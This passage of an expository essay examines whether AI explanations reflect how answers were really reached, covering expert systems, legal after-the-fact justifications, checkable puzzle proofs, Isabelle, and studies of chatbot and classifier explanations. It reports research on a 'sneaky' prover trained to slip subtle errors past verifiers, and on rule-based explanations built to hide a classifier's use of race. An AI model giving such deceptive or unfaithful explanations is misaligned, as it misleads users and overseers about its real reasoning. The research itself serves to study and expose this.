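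A further difficulty is that refuting a reconstructed explanation doesn't necessarily refute the plan. If the operator shows that the part isn't cast iron after all, RIETO may find another supporting rule, and the operator can refute one argument after another without ever reaching the one the planner relied on. Kühn and Birk could fairly reply that a plan with a good argument left may well be a good plan. The strength of that reply depends on how easily RIETO finds arguments for bad plans.

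RIETO could do better on Southwick's test without using a trace. It has collected the rules that oppose the plan by the time it runs the consistency test. If "Why?" displayed these alongside the supporting rule, the operator in the example would see the warning about vibration without having to know that "Info?" might show it.

### When a good answer is not enough

In their reply, Kühn and Birk assume that users care about little besides the quality of the answer. This is mostly true of cutting speeds, since a speed chosen for a bad reason may still be the right one, but it isn't true of every decision.

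In 1995, the US Supreme Court considered the case of an employer that found a respectable reason for dismissing an employee only after it had dismissed her. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Enforcement Guidance on after-acquired evidence and McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co* (1995) sets out the facts. McKennon had worked for the company for nearly 30 years when it dismissed her at 62. She sued for age discrimination and revealed, while giving evidence, that she had copied confidential financial documents to protect herself. The company replied that it would have dismissed her at once if it had known. It conceded for the sake of argument that it had discriminated against her, and two lower courts ruled that she could recover nothing.

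The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Copying the documents might have justified the dismissal, but it wasn't why the company dismissed her. The Court wrote in *McKennon* that the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have".

The later justification can still limit what the employee recovers. If an employer proves that it would have dismissed the person for the misconduct alone, the person generally can't get the job back, and back pay generally stops at the date the employer found out. To test such a claim, EEOC investigators look at how the employer has treated similar misconduct. In one of the guidance's examples, an insurance company dismisses a 55-year-old claims adjuster because it wants a younger image, then discovers that he had made $2,600 in false expense claims. It had recently dismissed two other adjusters for padding their expenses by $500 and $1,200,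 so it can show that it would have dismissed him too. This reduces what the company owes him, though it still broke the law.

The employer's actual motive therefore decides whether it is liable, and the justification affects only the remedy. A reconstructive explainer supplies justifications. If a program had recommended McKennon's dismissal because of her age, an explainer that knew about the documents could have built a sound argument for dismissing her without revealing the age discrimination. Researchers later coined the term "fairwashing" for the deliberate use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

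US law also requires lenders to give their real reasons when they refuse credit. According to a federal circular reposted by Compliance Alliance, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now marks its circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), as archived, but the circular attributes the duty to give reasons to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations. The law's purpose is partly practical. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the 1976 legislative history, which gives examples of reasons that people would benefit from knowing, such as a short time living in the area, a recent change of job, or finances that are already overstretched.

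Suppose a lender's program refuses an applicant because she has just moved to the area. A separate explainer finds that she also has large debts and gives those as the reason. The debts are real, and many lenders would consider them a good reason to refuse. She spends a year paying them off, moves again for a new job, and applies again, and the program refuses her again. If the lender had told her the actual reason, she could have stayed where she was and applied again later.

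The factors a lender used can also reveal unfairness that a sound justification would hide. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. If a program had relied on rent records and the explainer mentioned only debts, an applicant would have no reason to suspect that rent had played a part. Colorado has gone further than requiring reasons. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from January 1, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes. A bank could not do this with a reconstructed argument alone, because it would need a record of what went into the decision.

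The applicant's wasted year also illustrates the part of the original complaint that Kühn and Birk don't answer. They had asked whether the solver would apply the displayed knowledge to similar problems in future, but the three-solutions argument deals with one problem at a time. Suppose an operator has seen the cast-iron rule several times. The rule is true, but he mistakes it for a description of the planner and concludes that the planner will accept anything below 800 for cast iron. He stocks up on tips that work best at around 700, and then the next casting falls into another problem class, whose outline plan uses 300.

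Since Kühn and Birk agree that developers need a trace, a complete lathe system would have to record one anyway. A fifth button could show the same trace to end users. An operator could then click "Why?" to help judge the plan, and "How?" to work out what the planner would probably do with the next casting.

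## When can an explanation be checked without knowing how the answer was found?

A mathematics teacher who finds an integral by guessing can safely explain it through integration by parts, because her student can check every line. If an argument starts from true premises and each line follows from earlier ones, its conclusion is true, no matter how anyone found it.

If every step of an argument follows strictly from true premises, its conclusion can't be false, so checking one such argument is enough to show that the answer is right. The explainer can therefore safely choose whichever such argument is easiest to read. RIETO's arguments gave an operator less assurance, because RIETO might also have found an argument for a bad plan.

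### Dinner for four

*A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns, 2020) explains solved logic puzzles in this way. The paper's hardest puzzle came from someone who had got stuck on it and wondered whether it was correct. Four people order four types of pasta with four sauces at four prices, and the solver has to work out who had what. One clue is that whoever chose arrabbiata sauce is either Angie or Elisa. The puzzle also has two kinds of unstated rule. The first is that each person has exactly one sauce, one pasta and one price, and no two people share any of them. The second is that matches carry over, so if Angie chose arrabbiata and the arrabbiata came with farfalle, then Angie ate farfalle.

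A constraint solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. It may combine facts and clues in ways no person would follow, so Bogaerts and colleagues don't report what it did. Their explainer builds a new route from the empty grid to the full one. Each step uses a set E of facts already in the grid and a set S of clues and rules to derive a set N of new facts:

S ∪ E ⊨ N

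The symbol ⊨ means that N holds in every solution that satisfies S and E. One can check a step by adding the opposite of a new fact to S and E and showing that no solution remains. The explainer finds its steps in much the same way. It assumes the opposite of the fact being explained, which produces a contradiction, and then discards clues and facts until removing any more would make the contradiction disappear. The remaining clues and facts explain the new fact.

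The whole algorithm is a loop:

1. Work out every fact that follows from the puzzle.
2. For the facts still missing from the grid, find small sets of facts and rules that force them.
3. Give each candidate step a cost, and add the cheapest to the explanation.
4. Write its new facts into the grid, and repeat until the grid is full.

The cost function is meant to reflect how hard a step is to follow:

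f(E, S, N) = base(S) + |E| + 5|S|

Here |E| is the number of facts used, and |S| is the number of clues and rules. The base cost is 0 for a single unstated rule and 100 for several unstated rules without a clue. Otherwise it is 100 for each clue. If the grid already shows that the arrabbiata came with farfalle, concluding that it didn't come with the other three pastas takes one fact and one rule, so the cost is 0 + 1 + 5 = 6. The explainer therefore takes all the available easy steps before it uses a clue.

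The most expensive step has a cost of 108 and concludes that farfalle can't cost $8. The clue is that whoever ordered rotini paid either $8 more or $8 less than Damon. The grid already shows that Damon didn't eat farfalle, and that neither capellini nor tagliolini costs $16. The explainer can expand this step into an argument by contradiction:

- Suppose farfalle costs $8. Damon didn't eat it, so he didn't pay $8.
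- Farfalle then doesn't cost $16, and nor do capellini or tagliolini, so rotini must.
- By the clue, Damon paid $8 or $24. He didn't pay $8, and $24 isn't one of the prices.

A reader can check this by hand without knowing what the solver did. The explainer produces it by running the same algorithm from the opposite assumption, and keeps the result only if every smaller step is easier than the original.

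Bogaerts and colleagues tested the explainer on the restaurant puzzle and nine puzzles from a book. The explanations had between 83 and 122 steps. In each puzzle, about three-quarters or more of the steps used a single unstated rule, and no step needed two clues. Every step that combined a clue with other rules could be expanded into a proof by contradiction. But each explanation took between 15 minutes and a few hours to generate. They also measured difficulty only with the cost function and did not test the explanations on readers.

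Checking the steps doesn't check whether the clues were translated correctly into logic. If they weren't, every step can be valid and the answer still wrong for the printed puzzle. The software translates the clues semi-automatically, and a person approves its word list, because puzzle writers rely on background knowledge. For example, a clue may mention "the morning" when only one of the listed times is before noon. The puzzle itself may also be faulty. *SymStep* (2026), a study of step-by-step checking, reports that an automated test found two puzzles with two valid solutions each in a set where every puzzle should have had one.

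The restaurant explainer uses the same reasoning software that solved the puzzle, so one bug could affect both the solution and the explanation, much as one wrong rule could cause errors in both RIETO and its planner. A reader can check the explanation by hand, without relying on that software.

### Easier steps and faster proofs

The cost function assumes that smaller steps are easier. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample from Sudoku, in which an explanation of a cell that uses eight known numbers and one rule is easier to follow than an explanation of the same cell that uses four numbers and three rules.

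Their program learns which explanations people prefer by showing them two at a time and asking them to choose one. After each choice, it increases the penalty on the features that the rejected explanation had more of. In a trial, 30 people compared the learned explanations with the smallest ones. After 10 training choices, they picked the smallest more often, 52 per cent of the time against 25. After 30 choices, they picked the learned explanation about 71 per cent of the time. However, people may prefer an explanation without understanding it better.

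Training an explainer to give explanations that readers like would be risky when diagnosing a damp wall, because a householder might like a wrong diagnosis. In Sudoku, every candidate explanation has already passed the logical test, so readers' preferences affect only which correct argument they see.

Some solvers now write out a proof as they work, so that another program can check their answer. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) turn such a proof into an explanation of why a problem has no solution. They remove steps about variables that only the solver uses, replace the solver's versions of constraints with the user's originals, and delete steps that no later step depends on. They can then look for simpler reasons for the remaining steps, including reasons the solver never used.

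The table shows the results for 100 Sudokus with no solution.

| Method | Average number of steps | Average number of the user's constraints in the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's proof, trimmed | 85.9 | 7.5 |
| Solver's proof, trimmed, with new reasons | 62.6 | 3.4 |
| New search, ignoring the proof | 37.2 | 1.2 |

Wick had described, but not measured, the tension between following the solver and helping the listener. In these puzzles, explanations closer to the solver's route were longer and had harder steps, at least by a count of constraints. They were also much quicker to produce. Trimming alone was about 100 times faster than a new search, and even the slowest proof-based method was at least ten times faster. The new search ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 faulty models in a more varied set.

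These techniques can also answer practical questions. When an operator asked RIETO "why not 800?", it listed arguments for and against. A planner that works from strict constraints can instead prove that an alternative is impossible. *Why Not?* (2026) describes a planner that schedules imaging passes. To explain why it rejected an order, it forces that order into the plan. If the order can't fit, the planner finds a minimal set of constraints that conflict. For example, the order may need a pass that overlaps with one already serving another order. If the order can fit, the planner lists the orders it would displace and how much worse the plan would be.

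A minimal explanation can still be long. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), a student's request to take Programming Fundamentals in the fourth semester conflicts with a set of eight constraints, mostly about when courses run and which must come first.

Such a proof is only as reliable as the list of constraints. Bogaerts and colleagues point out that staff-rostering software usually lacks some relevant knowledge, especially about personal matters. It could prove from its constraints that a nurse must work on Friday night, and be wrong because nobody had entered that she would be at her sister's wedding.

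### Isabelle finds the proof again

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Everything it accepts must follow from a handful of axioms and rules of inference. Writing such proofs by hand is slow, so users often run Sledgehammer, a tool that uses other programs to help find them.

Sledgehammer translates the user's goal, together with hundreds of facts that might be relevant, into a form that outside provers can read. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer usually keeps only the list of facts the proof used, and Isabelle looks for its own proof from those facts. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of Isabelle, explains that the developers chose this approach because the provers' output was hard to interpret and often ambiguous. *Thor* (2022) describes the outside provers as relevance filters "rather than trusted oracles".

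*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) gives a small example, a proof that if 4 divides a number, then 2 does too. Sledgehammer returns one line, which tells Isabelle to use a built-in method called meson with the facts that 4 is even and that divisibility is transitive. The outside prover may have tried hundreds of failed paths before it found those facts, but Isabelle's check doesn't depend on any of them.

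This resembles REX at a fairly loose setting. The list of facts corresponds to the cues that pass the filter, and Isabelle has to connect them. But Isabelle accepts only a logically valid connection, whereas REX needs only a plausible one. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) notes that this reconstruction removes the need to trust Sledgehammer or the outside prover.

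The drawback is that Isabelle sometimes rejects a correct answer. *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) describes how Sledgehammer tries several of Isabelle's methods for one second each, but the available methods cannot reconstruct some proofs. The user then gets no proof, even though the outside prover may have been right. For a system meant to prevent mistakes, rejecting a correct answer is better than accepting a wrong one. Sledgehammer is still useful. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Böhme and Nipkow ran it on 1,240 goals, and it produced fully reconstructed proofs for 48 per cent of them.

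Isabelle's one-line proof is a poor explanation for a student, who would learn which facts matter but not how to combine them. Much longer proofs can also be checked without being understood. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a 17-million-line proof the day after its release, before anyone could have read it. This was possible because experts had vetted the formal statement and several independent programs had accepted the proof.

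### Solutions for a weaker reader

Most explanations are in ordinary language, which Isabelle can't check. In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train language models to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. They call this property legibility and distinguish it from explaining how the model reasoned. A legible solution lets someone judge whether an answer is right even if the model reached it by other steps.

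Researchers first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the verifier trains on the new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled it before. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful role and rejecting every wrong one from either role.

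The helpful prover became more accurate over several rounds, and people became better at judging its solutions. But it remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 per cent and the other model's at 80 per cent.

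The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle error, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of these subtle errors, although that result comes from a pilot study with flaws in its design. Someone who checks nine steps out of ten could easily miss such an error. A learned verifier can miss it too, since it only estimates whether a solution is right.

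Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a separate model could make an illegible solution readable without constraining how the solver reasons. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver for accuracy alone and then freezing it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier accepts it, while keeping the same final answer. In a "sneaky" role, the translator also argues for wrong answers to train the verifier to resist them.

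| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver with separate translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator avoided almost all of the loss. Kim and Lee concede that the single prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. They ran no tests with people and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

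Kim and Lee's design is very close to Wick and Thompson's. They call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, and 99.8 per cent of theirs did. This is a much weaker standard than faithfulness to the reasoning. REX's account of soil and salt would meet it, because both REX and the expert system conclude that the damp-proof course has failed.

Keeping the solver's answer is also a problem when the answer is wrong, as it was for 43 per cent of the test problems. In Kim and Lee's mathematical version of the game, the supposedly honest translator must then get the verifier to accept a wrong answer, just as the sneaky one does. Their training reward reduces this incentive by penalising an especially convincing solution, rather than crediting it, when the solver is wrong. But that requires knowing the right answer during training, and after training the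 verifier or the reader has to catch the mistake.

### When every step is plausible

Few fields have fixed rules like Isabelle's or known answers like those of school mathematics. In the damp house, each link in the explanation about soil and salt is true in general, but the links run from cause to effect. If the damp-proof course has failed, the wall will be wet at the bottom with salt higher up. The householder starts with the wet wall and needs to know the cause. A leaking pipe could also have wetted the wall, and the salt could be left over from damp cured years ago.

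The expert system's own argument by elimination is logically stricter, since its conclusion follows from its premises. But its list of three possible causes may be incomplete, because condensation or a blocked drain can also make a wall damp. The restaurant puzzle has exactly four prices because its author decided so, whereas nobody can guarantee a complete list of what can go wrong with a wall or a patient.

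Part of a medical explanation may still be checked strictly. XPLAIN's program reduced a dose of digitalis by multiplying it by a factor. Anyone could confirm the multiplication, but they couldn't tell from the arithmetic whether the factor was medically right.

Small doubts about the steps in a forecast add up. Suppose a forecaster predicts that bread will cost more next year because a drought will reduce the harvest, a smaller harvest will raise the price of wheat, and bakers will pass on the cost. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the whole chain has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. A chain of ten such steps has only a 35 per cent chance, even though a reader who checked them one at a time would find every one likely.

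Another forecaster could argue that farmers elsewhere will plant more wheat because of the drought, so the price will fall. Each step of that argument is plausible too. Plausible arguments often contradict each other, which valid arguments from the same true premises can never do, so an explainer could probably defend whichever forecast it received. A reader deciding how far to trust a forecast would want to know how often the forecaster had been right and whether the forecast took the extra planting into account. The reader can't learn the second from a reconstructed explanation unless it draws on a record of how the forecaster reached the prediction.

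## Do people decide better with such explanations?

Wick and Thompson proposed reconstruction because they expected it to serve end users better than a trace. To test this, researchers have to measure satisfaction, acceptance of advice and correct decisions separately. A householder who reads about soil and salt may like the explanation and agree to pay for a new damp-proof course, which is the wrong decision if the water is coming from a leaking pipe. When expert systems were common, researchers seldom measured any of the three.

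### What physicians asked for

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) analysed 146 physicians' answers to the Stanford group's survey, which asked what they would want from a program that gave medical advice. Eighty-five had registered for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty members or local physicians who had replied to a letter. They rated 15 possible requirements from −2 to +2, with higher numbers for more important ones. The table shows five of the requirements.

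| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Among physicians' priorities, explanation came first and perfect diagnosis second to last. Physicians could still care about accuracy without demanding perfection, since human consultants aren't perfect either. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, provided it could explain itself and was easy to work with.

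A program's explanations should help a physician notice when its advice is wrong. The survey could not test whether explanations do this. Teach and Shortliffe recommended explanations that are "understandable and persuasive", but persuading a physician helps the patient only if the advice is right.

The survey also doesn't show which kind of explanation physicians wanted, since both MYCIN's trace and REX's new argument could count as explaining a decision. Physicians gave a moderate rating to simulating their thinking, which slightly supports Wick's view that a program may solve a problem in its own way and explain the answer in another.

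### Twenty auditors

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports an experiment in which twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that offered three types of explanation, namely traces, justifications and descriptions of its strategy. The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

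The result fits Wick and Thompson's belief that users want more than a trace. But it isn't evidence for REX over rival systems, because a system can justify its advice without reconstructing an explanation. XPLAIN, for example, justified its advice from a record of how it had built the program.

Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions matter a great deal, depend on judgment and are hard to verify. Those are also the fields where a user's acceptance of a conclusion is the weakest evidence that it is correct. An auditor who accepts a bad conclusion about a company's accounts might not discover the mistake for years.

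Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, criticized earlier research for relying on simulated systems that generally gave explanations only after the recommendation. In their own study, users followed a system's recommendations more when explanations were available, which is also a measure of acceptance.

Which type of explanation works best can depend on what is measured. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies of programs that give advice. They list one experiment in which traces beat both justifications and strategy explanations on effectiveness, their term for helping people judge whether a recommendation is appropriate. The type of explanation made no difference to satisfaction. Justifications did best at changing attitudes in another experiment,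 but two experiments are too few to establish a pattern.

The review also covers a study by Rook and Donnell, who concluded that people need to understand an expert system's reasoning process to make good decisions with it. This conclusion is a problem for loosely coupled reconstruction, which leaves out most of that process.

Most designers of explainers did not test whether their explanations helped people decide better. Nunes and Jannach checked whether papers that introduced a new explanation technique or tool also evaluated its explanations in any way beyond a toy example. None of the 1980s papers did, and only 12.9 per cent of the 1990s papers did.

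Kühn and Birk report no test of RIETO with users, and Wick and Thompson do not appear to have tested REX with users either. Lacave and Díez note that explanation methods seldom reached real applications, so designers had few working systems in which to observe users.

### A classifier that used race

Later experiments on machine-learned models tested explanations closer to Wick and Thompson's idea, ones that reach the same answers by another route. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built such explanations to mislead people.

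Lakkaraju and Bastani studied bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, partly by estimating whether the person will flee or commit another crime. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a program should use for this prediction. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court, and to ignore race and gender.

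The researchers then built a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted it to use. They also built three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that imitated its predictions. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier itself or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to use it.

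| What the students saw | Same prediction as the classifier | Students who trusted the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules using race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules using none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules using only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani call the agreement between predictions "fidelity", though it is a much weaker requirement than fidelity in the expert-system literature.

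In a small example from their proof, every case has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. The classifier answers yes when x₂ ≥ 0. An explanation that gives the rule as x₁ ≥ 0 will match every prediction, though the classifier never uses x₁. In real data the match is rarely perfect, but other facts can stand in for race. A postal code, for example, may largely reveal it.

The study gives some evidence on whether a label could keep people from mistaking a justification for a report of the program's reasoning. Before the students answered, the researchers warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most of those who saw rules without race or gender trusted the classifier anyway. The warning clearly wasn't enough, though it may have had some effect, which the study couldn't measure because all the students received it.

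The groups had only about ten students each, and nobody made an actual bail decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani also deliberately left out what they knew would trouble the students. REX does not omit cues for that reason, but if its filter removed the cue about race, the reader would be in the same position as the students.

### Arguments for whatever the program recommended

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured decisions directly. In its studies, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer each time. The researchers chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84 per cent for the reviews and 65 per cent for the logic questions, so people could not do best by always following the system or always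 ignoring it.

Some participants saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence in it. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the recommended answer. For the logic questions, it was a written argument of one or two sentences.

No available program could write good arguments for the logic questions, so a researcher wrote the reconstructive explanations by hand. The researcher took reasons for the correct answers from a test-preparation book and made up arguments for the incorrect ones.

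On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time, better than unaided people or the system alone. When an explanation of the recommended answer was added, accuracy was 88 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

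The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes on books were mostly easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed these mistakes and begun to rely on the system less.

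People's opinions of the help did not predict how well they did. In one version, experts wrote the explanations, and participants saw evidence for a second answer whenever the system was unsure. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of these participants found the system's assistance useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. On the logic questions, the figures were 63 and 45 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many correct decisions they made.

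Greater acceptance can still be useful. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that when a system is better than people at a task, explanations can bring the joint performance of people and system closer to the system's own, because explanations tend to make people trust the system. But a designer who wanted only this benefit could instead tell people how accurate the system was.

### Asking why a wrong answer is right

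Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied explanations from chatbots. They gave 308 American adults eight questions each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly. An assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time, but participants didn't know how accurate it was.

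The researchers had prepared Theta's explanations by giving ChatGPT an answer and asking why that answer was correct. They did this for both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 questions. This is an even purer case of reconstruction than REX at its loosest setting, since ChatGPT received only the question and the conclusion. According to Kim and colleagues, the explanations resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they asked it just the question.

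For half of the questions, each participant also saw links to three sources, all real and mostly accurate. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

| What came with Theta's answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

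An explanation on its own made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated explanations of wrong answers almost as highly as explanations of right ones, giving them 5.51 and 5.52 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7 for how well Theta justified its answer. Kühn and Birk had argued that end users mainly need a sound idea of how good a solution is. These explanations gave people almost no help in judging this, though people found them much more satisfying than a bare answer.

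Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without explanation or sources, 65.3 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6 per cent when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

ChatGPT produced an argument for all 12 right answers and all 12 wrong ones, so the fact that it could argue for an answer was no evidence that the answer was right. A careful reader could have learned a little by looking for contradictions, which appeared in three explanations for wrong answers and in none for right ones. That left 12 right answers and 9 wrong ones with consistent explanations, so a consistent explanation raised the chance that an answer was right from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent.

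Despite this, explanations would raise people's overall accuracy if the assistant were usually right. Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and people respond to it as they did to Theta. They would be correct about 63 per cent of the time without explanations or sources (0.9 × 67.2 + 0.1 × 21.8), and about 72 per cent of the time with explanations alone. But if they accepted every answer, they would be correct 90 per cent of the time. Higher average accuracy may therefore mean only that people have become more willing to agree with the assistant.

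Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine believed its responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions to math problems encouraged some of them to believe this. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected the idea. The nine participants' belief is the confusion that critics of reconstruction feared, and it arose even though nobody had told participants that the explanations were faithful.

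ChatGPT wrote these explanations in the summer of 2024, and the questions were deliberately difficult. People might respond differently to explanations from a newer system or on a subject they know well.

### What helped people catch errors

Of everything Kim and colleagues tried, sources without an explanation helped people most when Theta was wrong. In those cases, people who opened at least one link were correct 37.0 per cent of the time, against 24.2 per cent for those who opened none. People who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

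One participant in the think-aloud study asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, which would make the answer wrong even if every multiplication was right. The participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources, found the mistake and corrected it.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. In its explanation for the question about Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Readers could see from these numbers that Brazil had roughly half. Across the three contradictory explanations, people were correct 30.3 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations, but about 70 per cent still agreed with Theta.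 The researchers found these contradictions rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In the bail study, the students caught the problem when they could see that the classifier used race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the classifier with an interactive tool, which could show how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. Bansal and colleagues mention a similar case from medicine. A model's explanations showed that it treated a history of asthma as *lowering* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and medical experts suspected that it had learned a misleading pattern.

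These explanations all gave readers something they could check against a source, a simple calculation or their own knowledge, and the check could show that the program was wrong. A fluent argument for the answer gave them much less to check. Readers can check a fact about Brazil without knowing how ChatGPT reached its answer, but to discover that a classifier uses race, they need to know how it makes its predictions, because a set of rules that leaves out race can make nearly all the same ones.

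Giving people reasons to doubt an answer may not improve their decisions if they can't find a better answer. Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for the two most likely answers whenever the system was unsure, much as RIETO could show an operator the rules that oppose a plan. People then followed the system less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

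Doubt can also lead people to reject right answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people did this more often when they saw sources alone than when they saw sources with an explanation, but they also accepted fewer wrong answers. If people responded to other assistants as they did to Theta, adding the explanation would lead to more correct decisions overall once the assistant was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If accepting a wrong answer did five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the assistant would have to be right about 87 per cent of the time before the explanation was worth adding.

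## How did the worry about rationalization return with machine-learned models?

Anyone who doubted one of REX's explanations could read the expert system's trace. Most machine-learned models have no comparable trace. Researchers call a neural network a black box because nobody can follow its arithmetic as a chain of reasons, even though all of it can be inspected.

Research on explanation had declined along with expert systems. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". When learned models revived the demand for explanations, Mueller and colleagues expected researchers to have trouble producing even the kind of trace that critics had found inadequate in the early 1980s. Many researchers built a second program to explain the learned model, and critics again objected that the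 reasons given were not the ones that had produced the answer.

### A simple copy of a complicated model

One common method is to run many cases through the black box, record its answers, and train a small, readable model, called a surrogate, to give the same answers. The surrogate might be a decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. A global surrogate imitates the black box on every case, while a local one imitates it only on cases similar to the one being explained. LIME, a widely used local method, fits a weighted sum of a case's facts to the black box's answers on similar cases.

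A surrogate has to pass a harder test than REX did, because it must match thousands of answers and REX had to reach only one. But a surrogate is built only from the black box's inputs and outputs, while REX received at least a few cues about how the solver had worked. If two sets of facts predict the answers equally well, nothing in the method favours the set that the black box used.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be the same as that model and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original model on 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a reader can't be sure which group a given case belongs to.

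This argument is less persuasive for explanations that cover only part of a computation. For example, MYCIN's answer to a HOW question was faithful even though it didn't reproduce all of MYCIN. Rudin's more important objection is that a surrogate may use entirely different facts from the model it explains, even when the two agree almost perfectly.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can use race as a substitute for them. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not depend on race except through those correlations. If so, ProPublica's model made COMPAS appear to use race when it doesn't, whereas in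 the bail experiment with law students, rules that left out race made a biased classifier look acceptable.

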